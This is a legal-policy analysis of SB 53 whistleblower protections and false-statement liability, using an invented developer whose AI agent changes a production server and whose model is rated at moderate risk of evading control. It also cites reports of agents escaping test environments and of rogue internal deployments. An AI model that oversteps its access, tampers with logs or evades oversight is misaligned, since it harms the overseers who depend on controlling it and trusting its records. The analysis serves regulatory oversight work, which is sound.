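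Covered employees are the people most likely to be among those readers, but many will not be. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition of a covered employee is unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A security engineer might know that monitoring was off for two weeks in March but not know what the company told OES about monitoring. The engineer could then report the lapse but could not say whether the summary contradicts it.

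An analyst should therefore ask early what the employee has read. Ideally it is the final summary, but the employee may have seen only a draft that lawyers later changed, or heard a manager describe the filing in a meeting. Someone who worked on the assessment may know its conclusion and only suspect that the summary softened it. Any of these accounts can justify a request to OES, but only one from an employee who has read the final summary is direct evidence of what the developer filed.

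An employee who has not seen the summary may do better to base a report on the developer's public documents. If the developer promised in its framework to assess a model before staff use it widely, and the employee knows that nobody did, the employee can allege a breach of the framework. The employee can also compare internal facts with a published transparency report, since the false-statement rule applies to that too. The Attorney General can then look for the same claim in the summary.

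An employee who alleges in an anonymous internal report that the last filing left out an assessment might also learn from the monthly updates that follow that the company has corrected the filing. But the developer does not have to disclose the filing, and internal reports matter more as later evidence of whether the company acted in good faith.

### Protection for reporting a false summary

LawAI says that the catastrophic-risk threshold is high and hard to calculate, and that it may deter employees from reporting a danger. A covered employee who reports a materially false summary does not have to meet that threshold, because the false summary itself violates SB 53.

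The Act also does not require the employee to be right, only to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. An employee would meet that standard if they had read in the summary that a human reviews every action by a coding agent and had logs of thousands of unreviewed actions, even if the summary turned out to concern a different agent. Someone who only assumes that the company must have misled the state would be in a weaker position.

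The good-faith exception complicates this, since a company could argue that its statement was honest and reasonable, so the employee had no cause to believe the company had broken the law. That argument should rarely succeed, because employees can seldom know what the people who signed the summary were thinking, and the protection would help few of them if it depended on such knowledge. It would still help to report any sign that the signers knew the summary was wrong, such as an email warning them about errors in the draft.

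The protection also covers a report that a summary sent privately to OES is false, because the Act forbids a developer to "make" a false statement and does not require that the statement be public. LawAI describes the ban as one on "publishing" false statements, and the committee's analysis refers to falsehoods in frameworks and transparency reports, which might suggest that confidential filings are excluded, but the Act's wording includes them.

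Employees outside the covered group depend on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which also requires reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation. It therefore does not protect an ordinary engineer who reports only a danger. An engineer who alleges that the summary is false avoids this problem, because the engineer is then alleging a violation.

Section 1102.5 also covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency. It therefore protects an employee who reports a false summary directly to OES, which already holds the document, even though SB 53's whistleblower chapter leaves OES out. Covered employees can use this route too. It would not protect a report to OES that alleges only a danger, which should go to the Attorney General.

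A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from making these disclosures to the Attorney General, but the Act does not specify whether the employee may copy the summary and bring it with them. A cautious employee could instead describe the summary and say where the company keeps it, so that the Attorney General can subpoena it.

The protection applies after the company has retaliated. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. LawAI notes that the Labor Commissioner's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue. An employee's own lawsuit for damages and an injunction is a more serious threat.

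Neither SB 53's whistleblower chapter nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, although LawAI thinks that one who works full-time for a single company over a long period might be able to argue in court for employee status. An outside tester who finds that a summary misreports the test results may be the best-informed witness but have no clear protection from losing the contract. The Attorney General could look for an employee who saw the same results. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, so staff who would never have called the hotline are protected if they answer questions once the Attorney General has opened an investigation.

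## Comparing the allegation with the summary, claim by claim

Once the state has both an employee's report and a summary, an analyst can compare them. The analyst has to do this claim by claim, because each document contains several claims, and some may be true while others are false.

The following case is invented. Larkfield, a large frontier developer, uses an unreleased frontier model called L7 inside the company. On 10 July it files a summary covering 1 April to 30 June. The summary includes these four sentences, from the most precise to the most general:

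- "No agent had write access to production systems between 1 April and 30 June."
- "Staff can use L7 without its safety filters only after two security officers approve, and we log every such session."
- "We monitor our coding agents and investigate unusual behaviour."
- "Risks from internal use remain low."

Write access lets an agent change a system as well as read it, and production systems run a company's live services.

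On 24 July a security engineer at Larkfield tells the Attorney General that:

- on 14 May, an agent running L7 changed the settings of a production server;
- from 3 to 17 June, nobody monitored the coding agents on the largest research cluster, about a third of the total;
- on 20 June, the safety team finished an assessment that rated the risk of L7 evading the company's control as moderate;
- in May and June, the chief executive and two colleagues secretly used L7 to read staff messages and plan how to win control of the board.

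### Splitting the documents into claims

A claim here is one assertion that can be true or false by itself. Larkfield's sentence about safety filters contains two claims, that staff need two approvals and that the company logs every session. The sentence about low risk also contains two, because "remain" implies that the risk has not risen since the previous summary. It is hard to check whether the risk is low, but the analyst can use the previous summary to check whether it has risen.

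Exact wording matters because an analyst who paraphrases either document may create a conflict between them or hide a real one. For example, "No agent had write access" is a broader claim than "no agent changed a production system", since an agent can have access and never use it.

The insider's report usually needs more work, because people describe what worried them and leave out details they take for granted. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists what a developer should record about a serious incident, including its start and end dates, the chain of events, the model involved and any evidence that the model caused it. An analyst can ask an insider for the same things. For the server, the analyst would ask which settings changed, which account changed them and how the engineer found out. If the engineer doesn't know, the analyst should write "unknown", because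 filling the gap from the summary would make the two accounts look more alike than they are.

The analyst also needs any annexes and earlier summaries, not just the latest summary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide written mainly for developers' safety teams, recommends that companies put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. It also accepts that a routine quarterly report may largely reaffirm the previous one. If a developer follows this advice, the latest summary may not contain the sentence that answers an allegation.

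### Matching the claims

Two claims can conflict only if they are about the same thing. The analyst should compare each pair on the model and version, the dates, the kind of internal use, the category of risk, and what the company knew when it filed.

A model's name often isn't enough to identify the version an allegation concerns. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public products, and Delaney and colleagues note that internal models change quickly through short-lived variants. The engineer may say "L7" and mean a version that Larkfield trained in May and dropped in June. A model may also be missing from a summary because the guide lets a company with several similar models report only on the riskiest, provided it explains why the argument extends to the others.

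The period a claim covers depends partly on its tense. Larkfield's claim about write access covers only 1 April to 30 June. "We monitor our coding agents" is in the present tense, so it most naturally describes the company's practice on 10 July, when it filed the summary. If monitoring had failed on 5 July and stayed off for a week, the failure would contradict that sentence even though it began after the period covered by the summary.

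When comparing the kind of use, the analyst should check what the developer wrote before asking what it was required to write. Suppose the agent changed the server during a training run. Larkfield could argue that training is not internal use, so it had no duty to report the change. But it wrote "no agent" without making an exception for training, and the false-statement rule covers voluntary statements about managing catastrophic risk as well as required ones. Larkfield might reply that any reader would assume a sentence in an internal-use summary concerns only internal use. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the company had written the limit into the sentence. The scope of the duty matters more when the summary omits the subject, because the analyst must then ask whether the developer was required to cover it.

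Comparing ratings within the same category of risk avoids false conflicts. For example, a low rating for help with biological weapons doesn't contradict a moderate rating for evasion of control. Larkfield wrote "risks" without qualification, so its sentence covers every category in the Act.

The last point to check is who at the company knew what, and when. A statement can be false even if its author did not know it was, but knowledge affects whether the good-faith exception applies and whether the company could have included a missing fact. If the security team opened a ticket about the monitoring failure on 4 June, Larkfield had more than a month to mention it in the summary.

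### Six outcomes

After matching a pair of claims, the analyst can classify the result as a direct contradiction, a half-truth, an omission, a difference of expert judgement, a change since filing, or no overlap. The classification describes how the claims relate if the insider is right, but not whether the insider is right.

Two claims contradict each other directly when they cannot both be true. If an agent changed a production server on 14 May, at least one agent had write access to production systems in the second quarter. Larkfield could respond by showing that "production systems" meant those serving customers and that this server ran internal tools, or that the agent only proposed the change and an engineer applied it. It would have a weaker case if it argued that it never granted the access and that the agent got it through a security flaw, because the company wrote that no agent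 "had" access, which also covers access gained without permission.

If the engineer is right, the monitoring sentence is a half-truth. Larkfield monitored two-thirds of its coding agents throughout the quarter and all of them by the time it filed. But an OES official would probably conclude from the sentence that monitoring had worked all quarter, and the company knew it had not. If Larkfield had written "We monitored all our coding agents throughout the quarter", the same facts would directly contradict it.

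An omission leaves out a fact that belongs in the summary without making any sentence there misleading, so an analyst can find one only by comparing the allegation with the whole filing. Leaving out the safety team's assessment of 20 June may count as an omission, because the assessment concerned catastrophic risk from internal use and the team finished it before the period ended. If "any assessment" means every assessment, Larkfield should have summarised it. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to explain why they leave out a type of evidence, because otherwise a reader cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR explained that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited abilities as an agent. SB 53 does not require such explanations, so the analyst will usually have to ask the company.

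The team's rating also conflicts with "Risks from internal use remain low", but this may be only a difference of expert judgement. Managers can read the same test results as the safety team and honestly reach another conclusion. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. One expert could call that risk low because the company could probably shut such a deployment down, while another could call it moderate because METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

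To find out whether a disagreement is about judgement, the analyst should check what evidence the rating depends on. Delaney and colleagues, like METR, sort this evidence by whether the model is able to cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the chance to do so undetected. If Larkfield rated the risk low because L7 was not capable enough to evade control, a two-week gap in monitoring does not affect the argument much. If it rated the risk low because monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, the gap removes a fact that the rating depended on, and the dispute is partly about facts. The analyst should also check that both sides mean the same thing by "low", since the safety team may not have used the definition in the company's framework.

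A change made after a summary is filed doesn't make the summary inaccurate. If the agent had changed the server on 14 July instead of 14 May, Larkfield's sentence about write access would still be true, and the analyst would keep the allegation to compare with the next summary. The developer may have promised to act before then. Under METR's example framework, a company would run lighter tests before giving a model new tools or giving new teams access to it, and would update its report on a model after a material change in how the model is used. Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days when a change undermines the earlier argument for safety. Neither recommendation binds a developer that hasn't adopted it, but a developer with a similar commitment in its framework should have a dated record of the change.

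Where the claims do not overlap, both can be true and neither misleads anyone about the other. The change to the server, for example, has nothing to do with approval for removing safety filters. Even a serious allegation can concern something the summary doesn't cover. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies, CalMatters reported that advocates of stricter regulation wanted to lower the threshold for incident reports to cover such cases. An insider could accurately describe such an incident without contradicting anything the developer had to file.

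The table gives the result for each pair in the Larkfield case, assuming that the engineer's allegations are true.

| Allegation | No write access | Approval and logging | Monitoring | Risks remain low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changed a production server | Direct contradiction | No overlap | No overlap | Difference of judgement |
| Two weeks without monitoring on one cluster | No overlap | No overlap | Half-truth | Difference of judgement, unless the rating relied on monitoring |
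| Safety team rated the risk as moderate | No overlap | No overlap | No overlap | Difference of judgement; also an omission from the filing as a whole |
| Executives secretly used L7 | No overlap on the facts so far | No overlap on the facts so far | No overlap | No overlap on the facts so far |

Only one of the sixteen pairs is a direct contradiction, and it involves the most precise sentence in the summary. The most general sentence conflicts with three of the four allegations, but those conflicts are mostly differences of judgement.

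### Secret use by executives

The allegation against the executives would probably alarm the public most, but at first it does not seem to contradict the summary. Larkfield reported on catastrophic risk, which the Act limits to three categories of incident and to harm above a threshold. A plan to win control of a board would not foreseeably cause harm on that scale, especially because the Act does not count a fall in share value.

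The closest category seems to be cyberattack and serious crime. Reading staff messages without permission might be a cyberattack, depending on how the executives got in. But the category covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in the wording that AGORA reproduces. If the three executives gave L7 each instruction and read each result, they supervised it closely, which takes its conduct outside the definition even though they were the people misusing it. A state lawyer could argue that supervision by wrongdoers is not "meaningful" because it does nothing to prevent harm. The company could answer that the category targets models acting alone, and that ordinary criminal law already covers people who use a tool to commit a crime. The company's reading fits the text better, but the state's position would improve if the executives had set L7 a goal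 and left it to work for days without checking what it did.

The oversight condition does not apply to the other two categories. An executive who used L7 for expert-level help with a biological weapon would create one of the listed risks no matter how closely he supervised the model.

Evasion of control is harder to apply. L7 did what its users wanted, so it did not evade their control. But the Act refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", and the developer is the company, not its chief executive. If the executives told L7 to hide its activity from the security team, the state could argue that L7 was evading the developer's control. Larkfield would reply that a chief executive's instructions are the company's instructions. The Act does not settle whose control counts when people inside a company work against each other. Even if the state won this point, it would have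 to show a foreseeable risk of harm above the threshold.

The allegation would conflict with the summary if, for example, the engineer added that the executives used L7 without its safety filters, through an administrator account that needed no approval and kept no log. Larkfield's statement that it logs "every such session" would then be false. The claim about approval is less clear. Larkfield wrote that staff "can" use the unfiltered model only after two officers approve, which sounds like a description of what the system allows, and the administrator account would contradict that. If Larkfield had instead written that its policy "requires" two approvals, the sentence could be true even though three people broke the policy, and the analyst would have found at most a half-truth.

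This conflict does not depend on whether the board plot was a catastrophic risk, because the false-statement rule also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Controls on the unfiltered model are part of managing that risk, because someone trying to make a pathogen could have used the same administrator account.

A more detailed summary would give the analyst more to compare. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report facts about insider threats to regulators, including the number of people with each level of access, records of security violations, and how the company monitors and logs use. If Larkfield had reported that six people could use L7 without filters, the engineer would only need to identify a seventh to contradict the summary.

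The executives' secrecy makes it harder to tell what the company knew. The staff who drafted the summary may have believed that the system logged every session, while the chief executive knew that it did not. The analyst should find out who approved the summary, and whether any of the three executives read it before Larkfield filed it.

### Weighing documents, logs and hearsay

The classification assumes that the insider is right, so the analyst must next judge how well the evidence supports each allegation. This depends on how directly the evidence bears on the exact claim. A genuine internal document can be poor evidence if it concerns a different version of the model.

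Suppose the engineer has a copy of the server's log, which shows that an account named for an L7 agent changed a setting at 02:14 on 14 May. The log is strong evidence that the account had write access at that moment, but weaker evidence that the agent made the change, because an engineer may have been using the account. The analyst should ask Larkfield for the record of who had permission to use the account and for the agent's record of what it was doing that night.

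The analyst should treat an agent's own record more cautiously than the server's, because it may include the agent's written reasoning or its description of its actions, and either can be wrong. Delaney and colleagues recommend testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and whether the model can hide reasoning in text that looks normal. Where the two records differ, the analyst should generally prefer the server's log if the agent could not have altered it. An agent with write access to the server might also have had access to the log.

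Missing entries are also ambiguous. The monitoring data for 3 to 17 June may be missing because monitoring was off, or because Larkfield deleted old data on schedule or moved them elsewhere.

The analyst should establish who wrote any other internal document, when, and whether it is final. A draft in which the safety team rated the risk as moderate shows that someone held that view, but later testing may have changed the team's view by 20 June.

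Finally, suppose the engineer heard about the rating from a colleague on the safety team and never saw the assessment. The colleague's remark is hearsay if the state offers it to prove what the rating was. It is still a good reason to demand the assessment, and the analyst may learn from it exactly which document to ask for. Several people repeating the rating would add little if they all heard it from the same colleague.

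California's rules of evidence make it somewhat easier for the state to turn such leads into proof. Under section 1271 of the Evidence Code, a court can admit a business record despite the hearsay rule if the company made it in the regular course of business at or near the time of the event, a qualified witness explains how the company prepared it, and the circumstances indicate that it is trustworthy. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data generated automatically by a red-light camera were not hearsay because no person had made a statement. The same reasoning should cover an automatic server log, though a court would still need evidence that the log is authentic. The colleague's remark would be harder to admit. Under section 1222, a court can admit a statement against a company if the company authorised the speaker to make it, and Larkfield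 would argue that it never authorised a junior researcher to speak for it about risk ratings. The state would do better to obtain the assessment or question the colleague directly.

### When the summary shows that the allegation is mistaken

A specific summary can also weaken the insider's allegation. Suppose Larkfield had written more about monitoring: "On 3 June we moved monitoring of the research cluster to a new system, which recorded 41,000 agent sessions by 17 June." The engineer may have had access only to the old system, seen its screens go blank on 3 June and concluded that monitoring had stopped. The engineer would then have been mistaken despite being honest and careful.

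The sentence is only the company's account, so it does not prove this, but the analyst can check it. Larkfield should be able to produce the 41,000 records, or a sample that the analyst chooses, with dates from throughout the two weeks. If it can, the analyst should drop this allegation. If it has records only from 15 June onwards, the engineer was mostly right and the summary contains a more serious misstatement than before.

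One mistake should not lead the analyst to reject the rest of the engineer's report. The engineer may be wrong about monitoring because of limited access to the new system and still be right about the server, for which there is a log. Such a mistake also does not mean that the engineer lacked reasonable cause to report the monitoring concern.

A general summary can't clear a company in this way, because a statement like "Risks from internal use remain low" gives no date, system or number that could show an allegation is mistaken. A developer with a good answer would have to provide it later, after the state has begun to investigate. Companies that expect allegations therefore have a reason to be specific, although lawyers may worry more about errors in a specific statement.

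### When the two accounts agree

An insider's account that matches the summary may not independently confirm it, because the developer wrote the summary and the insider may know only what the developer told its staff. If an engineer and the company's lawyers both relied on the same internal guidance for the claim that no agent had write access, an error in that guidance would appear in both the engineer's account and the summary.

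The developer also chooses what to include. An insider's account can match the summary on every safeguard it mentions, even if the developer has left out the ones that failed. Outside review may not remove this problem. METR had considerable editorial freedom in its study of the four companies, and access to their most capable internal models. But the companies supplied much of the information about how they used and monitored AI, and each decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Any of them could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. A developer that writes its own summary has even more control, because no outsider takes part.

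*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies produce evidence about risk and public bodies can check it. An employee's account that matches a company's summary helps to check it only if the employee learned the facts independently. The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the Legislature adopts them, an analyst could compare the summary and the employee's account with a third account that neither the company nor the employee wrote.

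Agreement between the allegation and the summary is more persuasive when it goes against the company's interest. If Larkfield admits in its summary that monitoring failed for two weeks and the engineer independently reports the same dates, the analyst can be fairly confident that it failed. The company had no obvious reason to invent the failure. It may have had reasons to understate how long the failure lasted or how many agents it affected, so the analyst should still ask for the records from the days just before and after.

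## Proving that a statement was materially false or misleading

To win a penalty under the false-statement rule in section 22757.12(e), the Attorney General must prove that a developer made a statement on a subject the rule covers, and that the statement was materially false or misleading. A contradiction between an employee's account and a summary does not by itself prove a violation. The rule exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Section 115 of the Evidence Code sets the usual civil standard of proof, so the state should have to show only that each fact is more likely true than not.

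No California court is known to have interpreted the rule as of November 2026. Both sides would have to argue from the text of SB 53 and from other areas of law, mainly securities law, where federal courts have spent decades deciding when a company has misled its readers.

### The speaker and the subject

The state must first show that the company is a frontier developer, which can be difficult because companies rarely publish their training compute. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But a company that has filed a summary would struggle to deny its status, since only large frontier developers have to file.

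The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to every frontier developer when the subject is the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or the way it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The civil penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the Act but faces no civil penalty under it.

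The subject of a statement in a summary should rarely be in doubt. A developer that describes its monitoring in a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments has more or less conceded that monitoring is part of how it manages the risk. It could more easily dispute whether a remark in an interview was about managing that risk.

### Whether a confidential filing is a "statement"

The Act does not define "statement", so a developer could argue that a summary is not one, because the rule exists to stop companies from misleading the public and the public never sees a summary. It could add that section 22757.15 penalises failing to transmit a "compliant document" separately from making a false statement, so defects in a filing should be treated as a failure to transmit. Courts also tend to read penalty clauses narrowly where the wording is unclear.

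The state could argue that the rule covers unpublished statements, because a developer violates it when it "makes" a false statement. The drafters used "publishes" in the next subdivision, on redactions, so they knew how to limit a provision to public documents. Section 22757.15 also covers failures to "publish or transmit" a compliant document, so the developer's argument about separate headings would exclude published frameworks and transparency reports from the false-statement rule too, leaving little for it to cover.

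The legislative history helps the state a little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the September amendments that narrowed the bill and did not mention one exempting the summaries from the false-statement rule. The Act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, also call for accurate information for "the government and the public". The law firm ZwillGen describes the duty to report internal-use risk to OES and the ban on false statements about "those risks" in a single sentence, which suggests that at least some lawyers advising companies read the two together.

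The state's argument is stronger. If a court accepted the developer's view, a company could falsify documents it files with OES without breaking the rule against false statements.

### Which errors are material

Suppose the state sues Larkfield, the invented developer whose summary a security engineer disputes. Larkfield wrote that no agent had write access to production systems in the second quarter, and the state proves that an agent changed a setting on one production server. Larkfield's statement is false, but the state must also show that the error was material.

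In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the United States Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. California has a similar test for ordinary fraud. In *Engalla v. Permanente Medical Group* (1997), the state's Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable person would consider the fact important in deciding what to do.

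Both tests assume that the reader has a decision to make. OES doesn't approve models or have to review the summaries, so Larkfield could argue that nothing in a summary can affect what OES does. The state would do better to rely on *Kungys v. United States* (1988), which concerned false statements in applications for a visa and citizenship. The Supreme Court held that a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body that receives it, whether or not it did so. An official who learned that an agent could alter production systems might question the company or ask the Attorney General for advice. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment study, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. On that view, an inaccurate summary does harm even if nobody acts on it immediately.

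The size of the possible harm matters too. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that had denied it was negotiating a merger. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Since a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of very great harm, the state could argue that even a slight understatement of its probability is material. Taken too far, that argument would make every error in a summary material, so a court would probably want to know what the error concealed. Larkfield's error was serious if the server held model weights or controlled the monitoring software. The sentence would still be false if the server ran the booking system for meeting rooms, but it would hardly be material unless the agent could have reached something more important from there.

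### Opinions

Larkfield also wrote that "Risks from internal use remain low". The main authority on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

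An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false statement of fact. "Risks are low because we monitor every agent" would be false if Larkfield monitored only two-thirds of them. An opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about the basis for it that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

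An OES official would probably assume that Larkfield's rating reflected the views of the people who assess its risks. But on 20 June, three weeks before Larkfield filed, the safety team had rated the risk of L7 evading control as moderate. The state would compare departing from that rating to ignoring a lawyer's advice. Larkfield could rely on another of the Court's examples, in which a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. A formal assessment by the team responsible for the subject looks more like the lawyer's advice than the junior lawyer's doubts. Larkfield's position would improve if it could produce a written review, dated before 10 July, in which qualified staff explained why they disagreed with the team.

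Larkfield might also point out that SB 53, unlike the securities provision in *Omnicare*, has no clause expressly covering the omission of facts needed to make a statement not misleading. But "misleading" would add little to "false" if it did not cover accurate statements that create a wrong impression by leaving something out.

### Half-truths and silence

The California Supreme Court addressed half-truths in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Several school districts had praised a school administrator in reference letters without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct that they allegedly knew about. The court held that the letters could amount to misleading half-truths because, having chosen to praise the man's character, the writers had to include the facts that materially qualified the praise. Larkfield's sentence "We monitor our coding agents and investigate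 unusual behaviour" is open to the same criticism. Once Larkfield chose to describe its monitoring in that sentence, it could not safely omit that monitoring of a third of the agents had failed for two weeks.

Silence is harder to penalise. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors alleged that a company had broken a securities regulation by not telling them how a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel could hurt its subsidiary, which stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against misleading investors, even if another rule required disclosure. The investors had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

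The same reasoning would weaken the state's case if Larkfield had left out the safety team's assessment and written nothing about the level of risk. SB 53 also requires a "statement", so the false-statement charge would probably fail and the state would have to allege instead that the document was non-compliant. The state might reply that a document headed "summary of assessments" implies that it covers all of them. *Macquarie* does not rule out that argument, because the Court expressly left open when a statement becomes a half-truth. The state could make the argument much more easily if Larkfield had written that the summary covered "all assessments completed this quarter".

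No California court is known to have applied *Omnicare* or *Macquarie* to SB 53, and neither decision would bind a California court interpreting a state statute. A judge would probably still find them useful, because SB 53's wording is close to that of the federal securities laws they interpret. But an investor can usually consult analysts, news reports and a company's other disclosures, while an OES official may have only the summary. A California court could therefore reasonably expect more candour in a summary than in a statement to investors.

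### Honest and reasonable

The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose Larkfield's compliance officer said that the company logged every unfiltered session, and sincerely believed it, but had never asked the security team. The statement might not have been reasonable. An executive who called a risk low while privately thinking it was high could not rely on the exception merely because an outside expert might reasonably have called it low.

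It is hard to determine what a company believed when several people contributed to its filing. Section 2332 of the Civil Code treats a company as having notice of what its agents know and should, with ordinary care, pass on. Larkfield's security team opened a ticket about the monitoring failure on 4 June, so the company arguably had notice of it when it filed on 10 July. But a company can have notice of a problem without being dishonest about it, and the ticket is stronger evidence that the statement was unreasonable than that anyone lied.

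The Act does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. The usual rule in California favours the state, because a party that claims an exemption from a general statute must show that it qualifies. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010). The rule fits the structure of SB 53, which sets out the prohibition and the exception in separate paragraphs. The developer also has the evidence of what its own staff believed and checked.

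A developer could answer that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the bill, a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one that was honest and reasonable. If that exclusion is part of the definition, the state must prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable, because section 500 of the Evidence Code makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim. The developer could also point out that the bill expressly puts a burden of proof on employers in retaliation cases but has no similar clause for false statements.

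That silence could equally mean that they left the usual rule in place, so the developer probably bears the burden. A careful state lawyer would still prepare to disprove the exception. The developer needs both conditions, so the state has to disprove only one. Reasonableness is usually easier to disprove because documents can show what the company checked before it filed.

### When an employee has already told the company

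An internal report can make the exception much harder to use, especially if the developer later repeats the statement that the employee challenged. Suppose a covered employee at Larkfield discovers the unlogged administrator account that opens L7 without its safety filters. The employee uses the company's anonymous channel, and events follow in this order:

| Date | Event | What it adds to the evidence |
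|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Larkfield tells OES that it logs every unfiltered session | The original statement |
| 5 August | The employee reports the account and attaches its settings | The staff who run the channel know of the claim |
| 5 September | Larkfield tells the employee, in a monthly update, that it has confirmed the account exists | The company knows the claim is true |
| 24 September | Larkfield shares the report and its response with officers and directors | Senior management has both |
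| 10 October | Larkfield repeats the July sentence in its next summary | The repeated statement is hard to call honest or reasonable |

The July statement may still qualify for the exception, because its drafters might honestly and reasonably have believed it. Larkfield would need to explain the October statement. If it had closed the account on 1 October and started logging every session, a sentence in the present tense would be true on the day it filed. Or the drafter might have copied the old text without knowing about the report. That would support the drafter's honesty, but the statement would be hard to call reasonable when the company had confirmed the opposite a month earlier.

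The quarterly sharing required by section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code covers the company's responses as well as the disclosures. LawAI regards it as one of the channel's most important features because it gives the board an overview of employees' concerns. It also gives the state a dated record of what senior people received.

But the sharing can come after the filing. If Larkfield had held its third-quarter sharing on 15 July, it could hold the next on 31 December and still have shared once in each quarter. Senior management might then not learn of the August report until after the October filing, and the state would have to rely on what the channel's staff knew and on the monthly updates. An analyst should therefore find out the date of the sharing, who attended and what they received.

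If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company has no duty to share the report with that person. This exception lets the company avoid alerting a suspect, but it also means the state can't assume the accused learned of the report because the company had to share it. If Larkfield's chief executive had secretly used the administrator account and approved the October summary, the state would have to use access records or witnesses to show that he knew about the account. That evidence would prove more than the report, since he would have known about the account from using it.

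If an employee reports the monitoring failure and the chief executive's misconduct in a single disclosure, the company might withhold the whole disclosure from the chief executive, who could later claim that he had not heard about the monitoring failure. Reporting the two matters separately leaves less room for that claim.

An internal report shows that someone made an allegation, which may have been wrong. LawAI notes that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" required for protection against retaliation. Officers may therefore receive some poorly supported reports, and a company can reasonably repeat a statement after a proper investigation has cleared it. A one-line dismissal by the manager whose work the employee had criticised would count against the company.

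These records may be hard to obtain. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The court has not ruled on these allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. Employees' copies of monthly updates could be valuable in such a case because they would show what a company had told its own staff.

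### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 depended on a disputed phrase. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the company had released the model without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities. The group read the framework as requiring OpenAI, once a model reached the "high" category for cybersecurity, to protect against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

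OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

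The critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of the documents and its finding about the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

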